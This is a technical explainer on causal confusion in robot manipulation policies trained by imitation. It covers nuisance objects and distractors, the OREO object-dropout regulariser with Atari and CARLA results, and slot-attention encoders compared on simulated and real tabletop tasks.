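# Object-centric inputs and distractor masking against causal confusion in robot manipulation policies

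## Why a robot trained by imitation can rely on the wrong objects

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task from examples. A person steers a robot arm through the task dozens or hundreds of times while cameras and joint sensors record, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar images. The learned function is called a policy, and it maps what the robot observes to its next action. Such policies can fold clothes or push a plug into a socket, but a policy that has been working can reach for the wrong place when someone adds an irrelevant object to the table or removes one.

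Object-centric inputs and distractor masking are two related remedies. An object-centric input shows the policy the scene as separate objects instead of one picture. Distractor masking blanks out the parts of the picture that the task does not need.

### Behavioural cloning and the cup beside the bowl

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. The demonstrations supply pairs $(s^*, a^*)$: what the robot observed at one moment, and what the expert did then. Training looks for the policy whose predictions differ least, on average, from the expert's actions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write this as

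$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s^*,a^*) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\exp}} \left[ \ell(\pi(s^*), a^*) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\exp}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the network can represent, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows with the mismatch between the two actions. The reason for an action appears nowhere in the formula.

In an example from *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaches a robot arm to make coffee, which starts with grasping a cup. In every demonstration, a bowl happens to stand just to the left of the cup. The robot can fit the data by moving to the cup or to the spot right of the bowl. Both rules give the same action in every recorded frame, so they have the same loss, as does any blend of them. Dai and colleagues work this out for linear policies. When they tried several existing methods on this task,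 they found that the robot could learn to attend to the bowl and then could not make coffee without it.

### Causal confusion, and why held-out data miss it

Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on something that predicts the expert's action in the training data but did not cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) introduced the term in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They illustrate it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. When the dashboard is masked out, a policy with the same architecture has to rely on the road, and it drives well.

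The usual way to check a learned model is to measure its error on data held out from training. This check is nearly useless here because the held-out coffee demonstrations come from the same kitchen, with the bowl in the same place, so a policy that relies on the bowl still has a low error. The worse of two policies can even have the lower held-out error. De Haan and colleagues drew the player's previous move as a small number on the screen of the video game Pong. The policy given this number had a lower error on held-out play than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played the game. They also reprint results from an earlier driving experiment in a near-photorealistic game. A policy with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it covered about half the distance and collided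 nearly twice as often.

Large recent policies can also rely on the wrong objects. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a food-packing task in which every demonstration began with two burgers on the table and the operator always packed one first. The models learned to treat one remaining burger as the signal to pack the fries, regardless of what had happened before.

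### Nuisance objects and new distractors

The bowl is a nuisance object because it is present in the demonstrations and correlates with the expert's action without causing it. A new distractor, an irrelevant object that appeared in no demonstration, causes a different problem. If a red kettle is added to the counter, for example, the policy's training has not determined how it should respond, because none of the training images included the kettle.

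In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how new distractors affect Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used policy that predicts short sequences of actions. They trained it on 100 uncluttered demonstrations for each of two simulated pick-and-place tasks, where it succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of trials. With competing objects and containers in the scene, success fell to 39.5% and 14.0%. On a physical arm, it fell from 17 and 16 successes out of 20 to none.

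Distractors in the target's colour often led the robot to pick the wrong object, but its motor skill remained largely intact. On the harder task, three such distractors cut the share of correct picks to 39.2%. After picking the right object, the robot still lifted it 93.8% of the time, and after lifting it, placed it correctly 95.5% of the time.

VLAs show the same weakness. In *Sight* (2026), π0.5 completed a two-armed holding task in 42% of scenes after training on it, but in 8% when two extra bottles stood nearby. *Distracted Robot* (2025) reports that the amount of clutter is a strong indicator of such a policy's performance.

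The two failures overlap somewhat, since a policy that grabs any object of the right colour has also learned an incomplete rule from its demonstrations. They still need different remedies, because colour is a property of the target and the bowl is a separate object.

The literature often does not distinguish between a policy that relies on a misleading cue and one that fails because the scene has changed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained ACT to pass a red cube from one robot arm to the other with six other cubes on the table. When they removed the six cubes, completed transfers dropped from 89% to 23%, which they call causal confusion. But the six cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration, so they could not predict which of several actions the expert would take.

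Their own comparison runs suggest a simpler explanation, that the policy was never trained on a nearly empty table. Training with six cubes in random colours and positions, which prevents the policy from relying on where a particular cube stood, raised success on the cleared table to only 34%. Training with one to six cubes, each number equally likely, raised it to 91%.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose the teacher records new demonstrations of the coffee task and puts the bowl in a different place each time. The bowl no longer predicts where the hand goes, so the policy has to use the cup. But the red kettle is still unfamiliar, and the policy may well grasp it.

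The teacher could keep the old demonstrations and paste pictures of assorted objects into them. Chavan and colleagues did this with synthetic competing objects, and success among distractors rose from 39.5% to 100% on one task and from 14.0% to 64.0% on the other. A policy trained this way would probably ignore the kettle. But the bowl still stands to the left of the cup in every altered image, so unless the pasted objects include bowls, the policy can use the bowl to predict the action as well as before. The demonstrations of Chavan and colleagues contained no nuisance object, so their results don't show whether the method would help in this case.

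### Is it causal confusion or covariate shift?

Researchers disagree about whether the nuisance-object failure has anything to do with causality. In de Haan and colleagues' diagram, the previous observation and action influence both what the expert does next and everything in the current observation, including the brake light. This shared past is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even though neither causes the other.

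Spencer and colleagues object that nothing in this diagram is hidden. The learner can observe the previous state and action. Seeing a state therefore tells it as much about the expert's action as setting that state by experiment would, or in symbols

$$P(a_t \mid \mathrm{do}(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Behavioural cloning would recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that policy. One explanation for its failures is covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, and in particular the shift that feedback produces. For example, a driving policy that has learned to repeat its last action will keep braking after it brakes once by mistake. Each error takes the policy further from the situations the expert demonstrated. If $\epsilon$ is the error per step, the total error over $T$ steps can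 grow as $T^2\epsilon$, whereas an expert who corrects the robot along the way would limit it to $T\epsilon$.

They have some experimental support. On seven standard control tasks, behavioural cloning from 25 expert runs mostly came close to the expert. They also repeated experiments in which earlier authors had reported poor results for cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and other model classes. They concede that a truly unobserved confounder would harm performance even with infinite data.

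Neither feedback nor a hidden cause explains the example of the cup and the bowl very well. Feedback plays no part because the bowl's position does not depend on the robot's last movement; the shift comes from whoever clears the table. The example doesn't need a hidden cause either, since the camera can see the cup. The consistency claim of Spencer and colleagues requires data that cover every situation, but no demonstration here shows a cup without a bowl, and ten thousand more demonstrations from the same kitchen would not add one.

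*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) sorts such cases better by separating non-overlap, where the robot meets situations outside the demonstrations, from confounding bias, where something unobserved affects what the robot sees, what the expert does or the outcome.

In their example of pure confounding, a robot chooses between an exposed and a sheltered route. The expert knows which way it is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind deflects. The wind also determines whether the exposed route succeeds. Although the demonstrations cover every combination of inputs, the imitator learns to follow the compass. In training conditions, it succeeds with probability 0.688, compared with 0.750 for the expert. When the wind blows more often, these probabilities fall to 0.396 and 0.583.

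Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some demonstrations more weight cannot fix this, because following the compass already minimises the expected loss for each individual observation. Choosing the right inputs does not replace reweighting, though, because it does not help a robot that has drifted off the demonstrated path.

Under this scheme, the cup and the bowl are a case of non-overlap, though the policy's reliance on the bowl still meets the definition of causal confusion. If a few demonstrations did show the cup alone, giving them extra weight would help. *CUPID* (2025) includes a real-robot case with such exceptions. The robot pulled a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, and each motion occurred more often, but not always, with one background colour. Removing the misleading demonstrations brought the success rate to 84%. When the correlation is perfect, there are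 no exceptions to weight, so the missing information has to come from something other than the demonstrated actions.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues treat the choice of name as secondary. They list driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, policies that copy their own last action, manipulation policies that distractors mislead, and generalist policies that tie actions to the camera's viewpoint. They write that each instance has needed its own fix, apart from the general but expensive remedy of querying an expert while the robot runs. None of the specific fixes "has been shown to transfer to another instance". This is their assessment of the literature, not an experimental result, so the fixes might still transfer.

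In one special case, a small network learns to add corrections to the actions of a large frozen model, using the moments when a human operator takes over. If the small network receives the large model's action as input, it relearns the whole task instead of learning a correction. In a simulated pad-placing task, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the small network lowered the success rate to 40.0% when it received the large model's action and raised it to 95.0% when it did not.

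Deleting an input fixed the problem, as masking the dashboard did for the car. This is easy when the misleading signal has a separate input channel, but a bowl is harder to remove because it appears in the same image as the cup.

### Three ways to hand a policy an image

A visual encoder usually turns the image into features, which the policy receives instead of raw pixels. Developers often freeze the encoder, meaning that policy training does not change it. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms that the features can take.

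- **Global features** are a single vector for the whole image. Cup, bowl and table all contribute to the same numbers, and no part of the vector belongs to the bowl alone.
- **Dense features** keep a grid. A vision transformer, for example, computes one vector, a patch token, for each small square of the image, typically 196 in all. The cup and the bowl mostly occupy different tokens, but nothing marks which tokens make up one object.
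- **Object features** are a small set of vectors, each meant to stand for one object or region. In the models that Chapin and colleagues built, ten such vectors, called slots, replace the grid.

Chapin and colleagues' structural bottleneck hypothesis is that representing the scene as separate entities should make a policy less sensitive to surface appearance and less reliant on spurious correlations. With the other two forms of representation, the policy has to learn the separation itself, from features that already mix relevant and irrelevant information.

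Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, suggest that slots prevent a policy from using a summary of the entire scene as a shortcut. Slots compete for patches, so each patch goes mainly to one slot and no slot can absorb the whole image. They compared the three forms under the same policy on a simulated task of picking up a cube and moving it to a target. The policy succeeded in 32.6% of trials with the global vector, 31.7% with a coarse grid of patches, and 55.0% with slots. The grid used more than twice as many tokens as the slots, so the amount of input does not explain the gap. But the test varied only the positions of the cube and the target, with no nuisance object or new distractor, so it supports the mechanism only indirectly.

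Giving the cup and the bowl separate vectors makes it possible to remove the bowl cleanly, but does not identify the bowl as the object to remove. The bowl's vector predicts the expert's action just as well as the bowl's pixels did, and the behavioural-cloning loss does not favour the cup's vector. Dai and colleagues make this point about VIOLA, an object-based method that they used as a baseline. They gave it perfect bounding boxes around five objects, but it still had to learn from the demonstrations which of the five were relevant, meaning that the robot must take them into account to do the task correctly.

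To judge a remedy of this kind, a reader therefore needs to know where its information about relevance comes from and which failure its experiments tested. The information can come from the demonstrations themselves, an encoder's earlier training, a person, a vision-language model that can name what an instruction refers to, or trials on the robot. The experiments may include a misleading object in the training data, or may only introduce a new one at test time.

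## Dropping whole objects during training: OREO

A teacher who cannot say which objects matter can still keep the policy from relying on any one of them by hiding each object some of the time during training. Suppose the bowl in the coffee example of Dai and colleagues is removed at random from half of the training images. The rule "move to the spot right of the bowl" is useless in those images, so the policy has to learn something about the cup as well. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) builds a training method called OREO on this idea. OREO applies a regulariser, a change to training that discourages a network from fitting its data with too narrow a rule, to whole objects. It uses only the demonstrations, so nobody has to label objects or tell the policy which ones are relevant.

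### Hiding the score in Pong

The motivating experiment used plain behavioural cloning in Pong, where both players' points appear at the top of the screen. Park and colleagues trained some policies on the original images and others on images with the points blanked out, then tested each policy on both kinds of image. The result of a game is the difference in points, which ranges from −21 to 21.

Policies trained with the points visible averaged 3.1 when tested with them visible and −15.6 when tested without them. Policies trained without the points averaged 15.9 when tested with them visible and 16.6 when tested without them.

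The figure of −15.6 is ambiguous because a blank strip at the top of the screen was new to those policies. The comparison on the original images is clearer. Policies trained on such images scored 3.1, while policies that had never seen a score display scored 15.9. The first group was more familiar with the images, which should have helped it, so seeing the points during training must have made its policies worse.

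In their slides, Park and colleagues call this a "lazy way" for cloning to fit the data. The policy's attention narrows to a small region, usually the most noticeable effect of the action, and misses a cause that is subtle or complicated. Blanking out the points fixes this in Pong, but only because a person knew that the points were irrelevant. OREO is meant to provide some of the same benefit without that knowledge.

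### Turning image regions into codes

To drop an object, the method must first identify roughly which parts of an image belong together. It does this with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that reconstructs the image from the compressed version. In a VQ-VAE, the compressed version is made up of entries from a fixed list called the codebook.

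Park and colleagues train the VQ-VAE on the demonstration images alone, without the actions. Its encoder $g$ turns an image $s_t$ into a grid of feature vectors $h_{t,1}, \dots, h_{t,L}$. For the Atari games, three layers each halve the resolution of an 84-by-84 image, which leaves a grid of roughly ten by ten locations. The codebook holds $K = 512$ prototype vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and each location takes the number of the nearest one as its code:

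$$q(t,i) = \arg\min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \lVert h_{t,i} - e_k \rVert_2$$

The decoder $d$ receives only the chosen prototypes, written $e_t$ for the whole image. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQVAE}}(s_t) = \lVert s_t - d(e_t) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[h_t] - e_t \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert \mathrm{sg}[e_t] - h_t \rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pulls the chosen prototypes towards the encoder's outputs, and the third, weighted by $\beta = 0.25$, keeps the encoder's outputs near the prototypes. The stop-gradient symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity treated as fixed, so the second term adjusts only the prototypes and the third only the encoder.

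Nothing in this loss refers to objects. Park and colleagues observed the connection between codes and objects when they coloured each location by its code in eight games. Things that looked alike, such as the paddles in Pong or the carrots in Gopher, had the same or similar codes.

### One coin toss per code

The second stage trains the policy. For each image, OREO tosses one coin per code: $m_k$ is 0 with drop probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, and $p$ is 0.5 by default. Every location then takes the result for its own code, which gives the mask

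$$M_t = \left(m_{q(t,1)}, m_{q(t,2)}, \dots, m_{q(t,L)}\right)$$

The policy $\pi$ has to predict the expert's action $a_t$ from the features that remain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OREO}}(s_t, a_t, M_t) = -\log \pi\left(a_t \mid f(s_t) \odot M_t\right)$$

Here $f$ is a second encoder, which starts as a copy of $g$ and is trained along with the policy. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies all the features at a location by that location's 0 or 1. Training also multiplies the surviving features by $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 by default, so that the policy's average input matches its input in use, when nothing is dropped.

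Suppose the bowl covers six locations, all with code 17, and the cup covers four, all with code 203. One coin flip determines whether the whole bowl is hidden, and a separate flip determines whether the whole cup is. In a quarter of the draws, the policy's input includes the cup but not the bowl.

Ordinary dropout, a standard regulariser, drops each number in the feature map independently. With a drop probability of one half, the chance of hiding all six bowl locations at once would be 1 in 64 even if each location held a single number. Each holds many, so some information about the bowl nearly always remains. DropBlock, a later variant, removes small squares of neighbouring locations. It can hide a compact object, but its squares don't follow object outlines, and it can remove both Pong paddles together only by chance.

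Park and colleagues compute the codes once, store them, and draw five masks for each image. Training on 50,000 images took six hours on one GPU, compared with three for behavioral cloning, mostly because of the extra VQ-VAE. The trained policy doesn't need the VQ-VAE or the masks, so it runs as fast as one trained by behavioral cloning.

### Twenty-seven Atari games

The main test used 27 Atari games. The demonstrations were the last 20 or 50 games that DQN, a game-playing program, recorded during its training. Park and colleagues printed the previous action as a small number in a corner of each image, as de Haan and colleagues had done. DQN had played without this number, so the number did not influence its actions. When the policy trained on these demonstrations plays, the number shows that policy's own previous action.

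They report human-normalised scores, on which random play gets 0% and a human player 100%:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

| Human-normalised score over 27 games | Cloning | Dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action printed, mean | 73.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% | 105.6% |
| Previous action printed, median | 44.1% | 47.4% | 49.8% | 51.2% |
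| Unaltered games, mean | 82.0% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 114.9% |
| Unaltered games, median | 46.7% | 53.3% | 47.7% | 53.6% |

With the number printed, OREO had the best score of eight methods on 15 games and beat cloning on 25. It scored 522.8 against cloning's 241.4 in the racing game Enduro, and 14.2 against 3.2 in Pong. It did worse than cloning in Asterix (180.8 against 292.2, with large differences between runs) and Breakout (4.2 against 5.7). The method of de Haan and colleagues normally relies on trials in the game, and averaged 71.7% without them.

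OREO's lead is much smaller on the median than on the mean. A few games with very high scores can raise a mean over 27 games. On the median, OREO led DropBlock by only 1.4 points, and in the unaltered games it led ordinary dropout by 0.3.

The results on the unaltered games also make it harder to tell why OREO helps. Its mean was 32.4 points above cloning's with the number printed and 32.9 points above without it. Park and colleagues take the 32.9-point gain as evidence that nuisances occur naturally in these games, as the points do in Pong. But dropping large chunks of the features might also help for reasons unrelated to nuisances, since policies trained on a few dozen games overfit in many ways.

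More directly, the printed number lowered cloning's mean score by 8.8 points and OREO's by 9.3. OREO lost somewhat less as a proportion of its starting score (8% against 11%), but this is a small difference for a method designed to protect against this kind of cue. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) reran the comparison with human demonstrations on 15 games and found similar results, with OREO improving on cloning by an average of 11.3% with the number and 13.0% without it.

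OREO can also fail badly. In the unaltered version of DemonAttack, cloning scored 238.8, while OREO scored 0.0 in all eight runs. In the version with the number printed, OREO scored 224.5. Scoring zero in every run looks more like a training failure than a gradual loss of skill.

One side experiment bears on how to find relevant objects. DropBottleneck learns to discard the parts of an input that do not help predict a chosen target. Park and colleagues set the expert's action as the target and tested the method on four of the games with the number printed. It beat OREO in one, CrazyClimber, but scored only 8.2 in Pong. They had expected it to fall short because the nuisance and the true cause both predict the expert's action.

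### The encoder's contribution, and a driving test

As an alternative to OREO, Park and colleagues tried training the policy directly on the VQ-VAE's features with the encoder frozen. On eight of the games, this averaged 41.3%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary cloning from images. Adding dropout raised the figure to 45.7% and adding DropBlock raised it to 53.0%, while the full OREO method reached 100.1%. Park and colleagues argue that a network trained for reconstruction loses the fine detail that a policy needs. In Pong, for example, the ball is only a few pixels and hardly affects the reconstruction error, but the right move depends on it.

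This ablation shows that the encoder has to keep learning. It does not isolate the effect of the masks, because none of the frozen-encoder policies used OREO's masks. The main comparison does not isolate that effect either. In the official code (*OREO*, 2021), the training command for OREO loads a trained VQ-VAE, but the commands for cloning, dropout and DropBlock do not, so OREO's encoder started from weights already trained on the game's images. Training a policy from the same weights without masks would have shown how much this pretraining helped, but the published comparisons do not include such a policy.

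The last experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with 150 expert demonstrations recorded in daytime. Each task had 25 routes, and the figures are success rates averaged over four runs.

| CARLA task | Cloning | Dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 75.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigation | 16.9% | 30.4% | 21.7% | 35.7% |
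| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 30.0% |

OREO was best on all four tasks, but ordinary dropout accounts for more than half of the improvement on each. On the two navigation tasks, OREO beat dropout by about 5 and 4 points, with standard deviations of 4.5 to 10.7 points. Park and colleagues neither added nuisances to the driving images nor removed any, so the results show that driving improved but not what the policies relied on.

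### How much protection does equal attention give?

Park and colleagues justify OREO on the principle that a policy should attend to all objects if it cannot find out which ones are causes. The policy then at least uses the true cause, along with whatever else predicts the action.

OREO creates the case missing from the coffee demonstrations, a cup without a bowl. But it also creates just as many feature maps with a bowl and no cup, and it trains the policy to predict the same action in both cases. Because of this symmetry, the artificial cases don't show which object the expert was using.

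A linear example with two inputs shows the consequence exactly. Let $y$ be the expert's action, with mean 0 and variance 1. The cup input is $x_c = y + n$, where $n$ is independent measurement noise with variance 0.25. The bowl input is $x_b = y$ in training, so it predicts the action perfectly. At test time someone has moved the bowl, and $x_b$ is independent of $y$ and $n$, with variance 1. The policy predicts $w_c x_c + w_b x_b$ and is trained to minimise the squared error.

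Cloning chooses $w_c = 0$ and $w_b = 1$. This fits the training data perfectly, and any weight on the cup would only add noise. At test time the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - x_b)^2\right] = 1 + 1 = 2.0$$

which is twice the error of a policy that always predicts 0.

With dropout at $p = 0.5$, each input vanishes half the time and counts double when present. Its multiplier is 0 or 2, with mean 1 and variance 1. Averaged over the coin tosses, the training loss becomes

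$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - w_c x_c - w_b x_b)^2\right] + w_c^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_c^2] + w_b^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_b^2]$$

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) equates dropout in linear regression with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights) on normalised inputs. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) gives the penalty's strength as $1/\alpha - 1$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of keeping an input. Here $\alpha = 0.5$, so the strength is 1.

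Since $\mathbb{E}[x_c^2] = 1.25$, $\mathbb{E}[x_b^2] = 1$, and every covariance in training is 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$2.5\,w_c + w_b = 1, \qquad w_c + 2\,w_b = 1$$

The solution is $w_c = 0.25$ and $w_b = 0.375$. At test time the error is

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 0.25^2 \times 0.25 + 0.375^2 \approx 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.72$$

A policy that sees only the cup chooses $w_c = 1/1.25 = 0.8$, and its error is $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.20$.

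Dropout thus removes nearly two thirds of cloning's error, but leaves more than three times the error of a policy manually set to ignore the bowl. The bowl still has the larger weight because it was the better predictor in training. Most of the remaining error comes from the dropout policy's weak response to the cup.

The ordering is the same in Pong. With the points on the screen and no printed number, cloning scored 3.7 and OREO scored 12.5. In the earlier experiment, the policies trained without the points scored 15.9. These results come from separate runs, so the comparison is only approximate.

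Raising the drop probability $p$ can help a good deal, but it does not eliminate the nuisance's influence. As $p$ rises, the cup's weight grows relative to the bowl's, but the ratio never reaches 0.8, and both weights shrink towards zero. Even with the best possible rescaling of the policy's output, the test error would stay above 0.64. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' tests on eight games, where scores improved as $p$ went from 0.25 to 0.75.

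Additional nuisances increase the error, although an object unrelated to the action gets no weight in this example and does no harm. Suppose five objects, each with its own code, stand in a fixed relation to the cup in every demonstration. The cup's weight then falls to 0.10, and the five nuisances together get 0.75. If all five move independently at test time, the error is 0.93, barely lower than the error from always predicting 0.

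The example favors dropout because a linear policy has to use the same weight for the cup whether or not the bowl is visible. A neural network could learn to follow the bowl whenever it is visible and use the cup only when the bowl is missing, which would give a lower training loss than equal attention to both. With no objects dropped at deployment, it would make the same mistakes as the cloned policy. The Atari scores suggest that real networks do not fully adopt this rule, but OREO's loss does not prevent it.

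### Codes are only roughly objects

The linear example assumed that one coin controls the cup and another controls the bowl, but a VQ-VAE does not guarantee this. Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024) point out in *Neural Language of Thought Models* that VQ-VAE codes describe small patches and miss the structure of the whole scene, including which patches belong to the same object.

An object can therefore span several codes. Park and colleagues found that similar things had "the same or similar" codes, but the mask drops each code independently, even when two are similar. If the bowl's rim, side and shadow have three different codes, the mask drops all three in only one draw out of eight at $p = 0.5$. In the other seven, at least one remains and shows where the bowl is.

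Two objects can also share a code. A white cup and a white bowl may look identical in a small patch, so one coin flip hides both, and the policy never sees the cup without the bowl. In the linear example, a shared coin gives weights of 0 for the cup and 0.5 for the bowl, so the policy still relies on the bowl alone, but with a smaller weight. Codebook size affects both problems, since a small codebook forces different objects to share codes and a large one splits single objects across several codes. Park and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 512 codes and report that too small or too large a codebook can harm performance.

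A third weakness is that the mask removes the encoder's features, which already combine information from different parts of the image. Based on the layer sizes that Park and colleagues list, the features at one location can draw on a window about 70 pixels wide in an image 84 pixels wide. Information about a masked object can therefore reach the policy through neighbouring locations that have other codes. The experiments do not measure how much information reaches the policy this way.

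Park and colleagues name two limits of OREO. It works only on images, so it cannot help a policy that reads joint angles or object coordinates. It also does not infer cause and effect. They consider doing so from images an open problem and regard attention to all objects as a reasonable direction in the meantime.

They also list robotic manipulation as a possible application, alongside video games and driving, but did not test it. OREO would be harder to apply there. An Atari object looks nearly the same every time it appears, which makes it easier to recognise with a codebook, whereas a cup's appearance changes with the lighting, the camera angle and the hand in front of it. Demonstrations are also scarcer, and with only five recorded games OREO lost its advantage over dropout and DropBlock, which Park and colleagues attribute to unstable VQ-VAE training on so little data.

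The nuisance would also be different. In the Atari demonstrations, the printed number sat in a fixed corner and sometimes failed to predict the next move, so a policy could learn from the exceptions. The coffee demonstrations contain no such exceptions, because the bowl always predicts the next move correctly.

None of OREO's experiments tested new distractors. Dropping codes trains a policy to work when familiar objects are missing, but it doesn't specifically train the policy to ignore unfamiliar ones.

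## Splitting the scene into slots without labels

OREO hides objects by dropping image codes, which match objects only roughly. Slot attention also needs no labels, but it groups the patches of each image separately, and its groups follow objects more closely. Ideally, the policy then receives one vector for the cup, one for the bowl and a few for everything else.

### How slots divide up an image

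*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention as a module that sits on top of a visual encoder. It takes $N$ feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one per image location, and produces $K$ slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The slots start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and spread, so no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object.

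Each round starts by scoring how well every patch matches every slot:

$$M_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space with $D$ dimensions. The scores then become attention weights:

$$\mathrm{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{i,l}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over slots, so each patch's weights sum to 1 across the slots. Slots therefore compete for each patch, because one slot can gain weight on it only if others lose weight. In ordinary attention the sum would run over patches, and every slot could put most of its weight on the same conspicuous patch.

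Each slot then collects a weighted mean of the patches it has won:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{\mathrm{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \mathrm{attn}_{l,j}}, \qquad u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{i,j}\, v(x_i)$$

where $v$ is a third learned map. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that merges an old state with new input, combines $s_j$ and $u_j$ into the slot's next value. The module recomputes the scores with the new slots and repeats the whole step, three times in the original experiments. Locatello and colleagues compare this to soft k-means clustering, which shares each data point among several cluster centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its points.

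Suppose the cup covers four patches, the bowl covers six, and there are two slots. After the first scoring, each cup patch scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, and each bowl patch scores 0 with slot A and 2 with slot B. Slot A's weight is then $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ on each cup patch and 0.12 on each bowl patch. Its mean is therefore about 83% cup, since $4 \times 0.88 = 3.52$ and $6 \times 0.12 = 0.72$. In the next round, slot A resembles the cup more than before, so the scores move further apart and the cup's share of slot A's mean grows.

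All slots share the same learned parameters, so shuffling the initial slots only shuffles the output. A user can therefore change the number of slots after training. The cup may also land in slot 2 in one image and slot 5 in the next, so a policy has to recognise it by what the slot contains.

### Reconstructing features in place of pixels

The module needs a training signal that makes it group patches by object. Locatello and colleagues trained it to reconstruct the image, with each slot producing its own region. On CLEVR6, which contains computer-rendered scenes of a few simple solids, the groups matched the true objects almost perfectly (98.8% on a standard clustering score).

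The recipe fails on photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) offers an explanation: a network can cut pixel error quickly by getting the colours roughly right, which requires no notion of an object unless every object has its own colour. The paper's model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the output of a frozen encoder instead. That encoder is DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, whose features are fairly uniform within an object. If $h$ is the grid of DINO features and $z$ the set of slots, training minimises

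$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \lVert y - h \rVert^2, \qquad y = \mathrm{Decoder}(z)$$

In the simpler of two decoders, slot $k$ predicts a full grid of features $\hat{y}_k$ and a map $\alpha_k$ of where it is active. A softmax across slots turns the maps into masks, and the masks weight the predictions:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{y}_k \odot m_k, \qquad m_k = \mathrm{softmax}_k\, \alpha_k$$

Most of the improvement comes from changing the target from pixels to DINO features. When the researchers fed DINO features into slot attention but kept pixels as the target, the masks came out as stripes. When they trained an encoder from scratch with DINO features as the target, it found objects about as well as the pretrained one.

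DINOSAUR still has no fixed definition of an object. Related objects sometimes share a slot, and whether an object stays whole or splits into parts depends on the number of slots. The paper acknowledges that a fixed number is often inappropriate. These errors can be acceptable when dividing up a photograph, but a robot may miss a cup that shares a slot with its surroundings.

### Slots against other encoders on the same policy

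Chapin and colleagues ran the largest test of slots in manipulation. Their structural bottleneck hypothesis is that representing a scene as separate entities makes a policy more robust. They compared slot encoders with five standard encoders and a baseline built from segmentation masks. They froze every encoder and trained the same transformer policy on top of each. The policy takes visual features, joint readings and an encoded instruction over several time steps, and the visual features can be one vector, ten slots or 196 patch tokens.

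Their slot model updates DINOSAUR by using the newer DINOv2 encoder and carrying slots over from one video frame to the next. One version learned its grouping from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and another from a mixture of robot videos. The COCO version is the fairer comparison with plain DINOv2, because it uses the same frozen backbone and was not trained on robot data.

The tests used MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and four tasks on a physical Franka arm, such as putting cans into a bin. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of each real task. They then added new distractors or changed textures, and in simulation they also changed the lighting. The table gives success rates for some of the encoders. Theia is distilled from several large vision models, and ResNet-50 is an older image classifier.

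| Encoder | MetaWorld, distractors | MetaWorld, textures | MetaWorld, lighting | Real robot, distractors | Real robot, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| Slots (COCO) | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| Slots (robot video) | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

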